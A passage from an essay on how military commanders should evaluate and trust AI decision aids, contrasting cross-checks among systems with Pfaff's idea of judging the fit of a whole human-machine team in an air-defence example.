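This check would tend to reject the plans that Hill and Blair want to save. If each of three independent systems has a one in five chance of finding a brilliant but unusual plan, all three will find it less than 1 percent of the time. They will agree far more often on a conventional one. The systems could instead evaluate each other's plans, which is easier than inventing them, but research on correlated errors in language models suggests they might share the same mistakes. Artillery problems also have a correct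 answer, which crews can check by watching where the shell lands, but commanders cannot check a campaign plan this way before the battle.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College distinguishes "puzzles", which have a right answer, from "mysteries", which don't. Labelling a track "bomber" is a puzzle, while choosing between Plan A and Plan B is closer to a mystery, because even a successful plan may have rested on bad reasoning. Pfaff also warns that a very reliable machine can be dangerous because its users stop paying attention and lose their skills.

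For mysteries, Pfaff wants armies to judge the whole team of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its environment. The team should notice relevant information and present it clearly, form plausible explanations of what is happening, and revise them as events unfold. Pfaff thus cares more about the team's ability to explain the battle than about the model's explainability. At the air-defence headquarters, good fit might mean that when the "bombers" turn away from the airfield, the staff ask whether the raid was a feint before the aid has finished ranking new plans. Commanders would judge the fit again in each decision cycle.

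Fit is much harder to test than reliability. Pfaff sets no minimum standard, so a test office would struggle to reject a poor system. A fluent language model can also produce plausible explanations of almost any situation. Pfaff's method needs feedback from repeated decisions. He compares trust in such a team to hunting by a predator, which can miss some of its prey and survive, but an air-defence commander may lose the airfield in the first raid. An army that seldom fights would have to judge fit mostly from exercises, which have all the weaknesses that Chinese engineers have described.

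The three proposals suit different parts of the commander's problem. To judge the label "bomber", she mostly needs the aid's test record under tonight's conditions and a second source, and a handler's experience would help her assess both. A record of past successes is less useful for choosing a plan. For that, she needs an explanation of the battle and the assumptions behind the ranking, which she and her staff can dispute without understanding the network.
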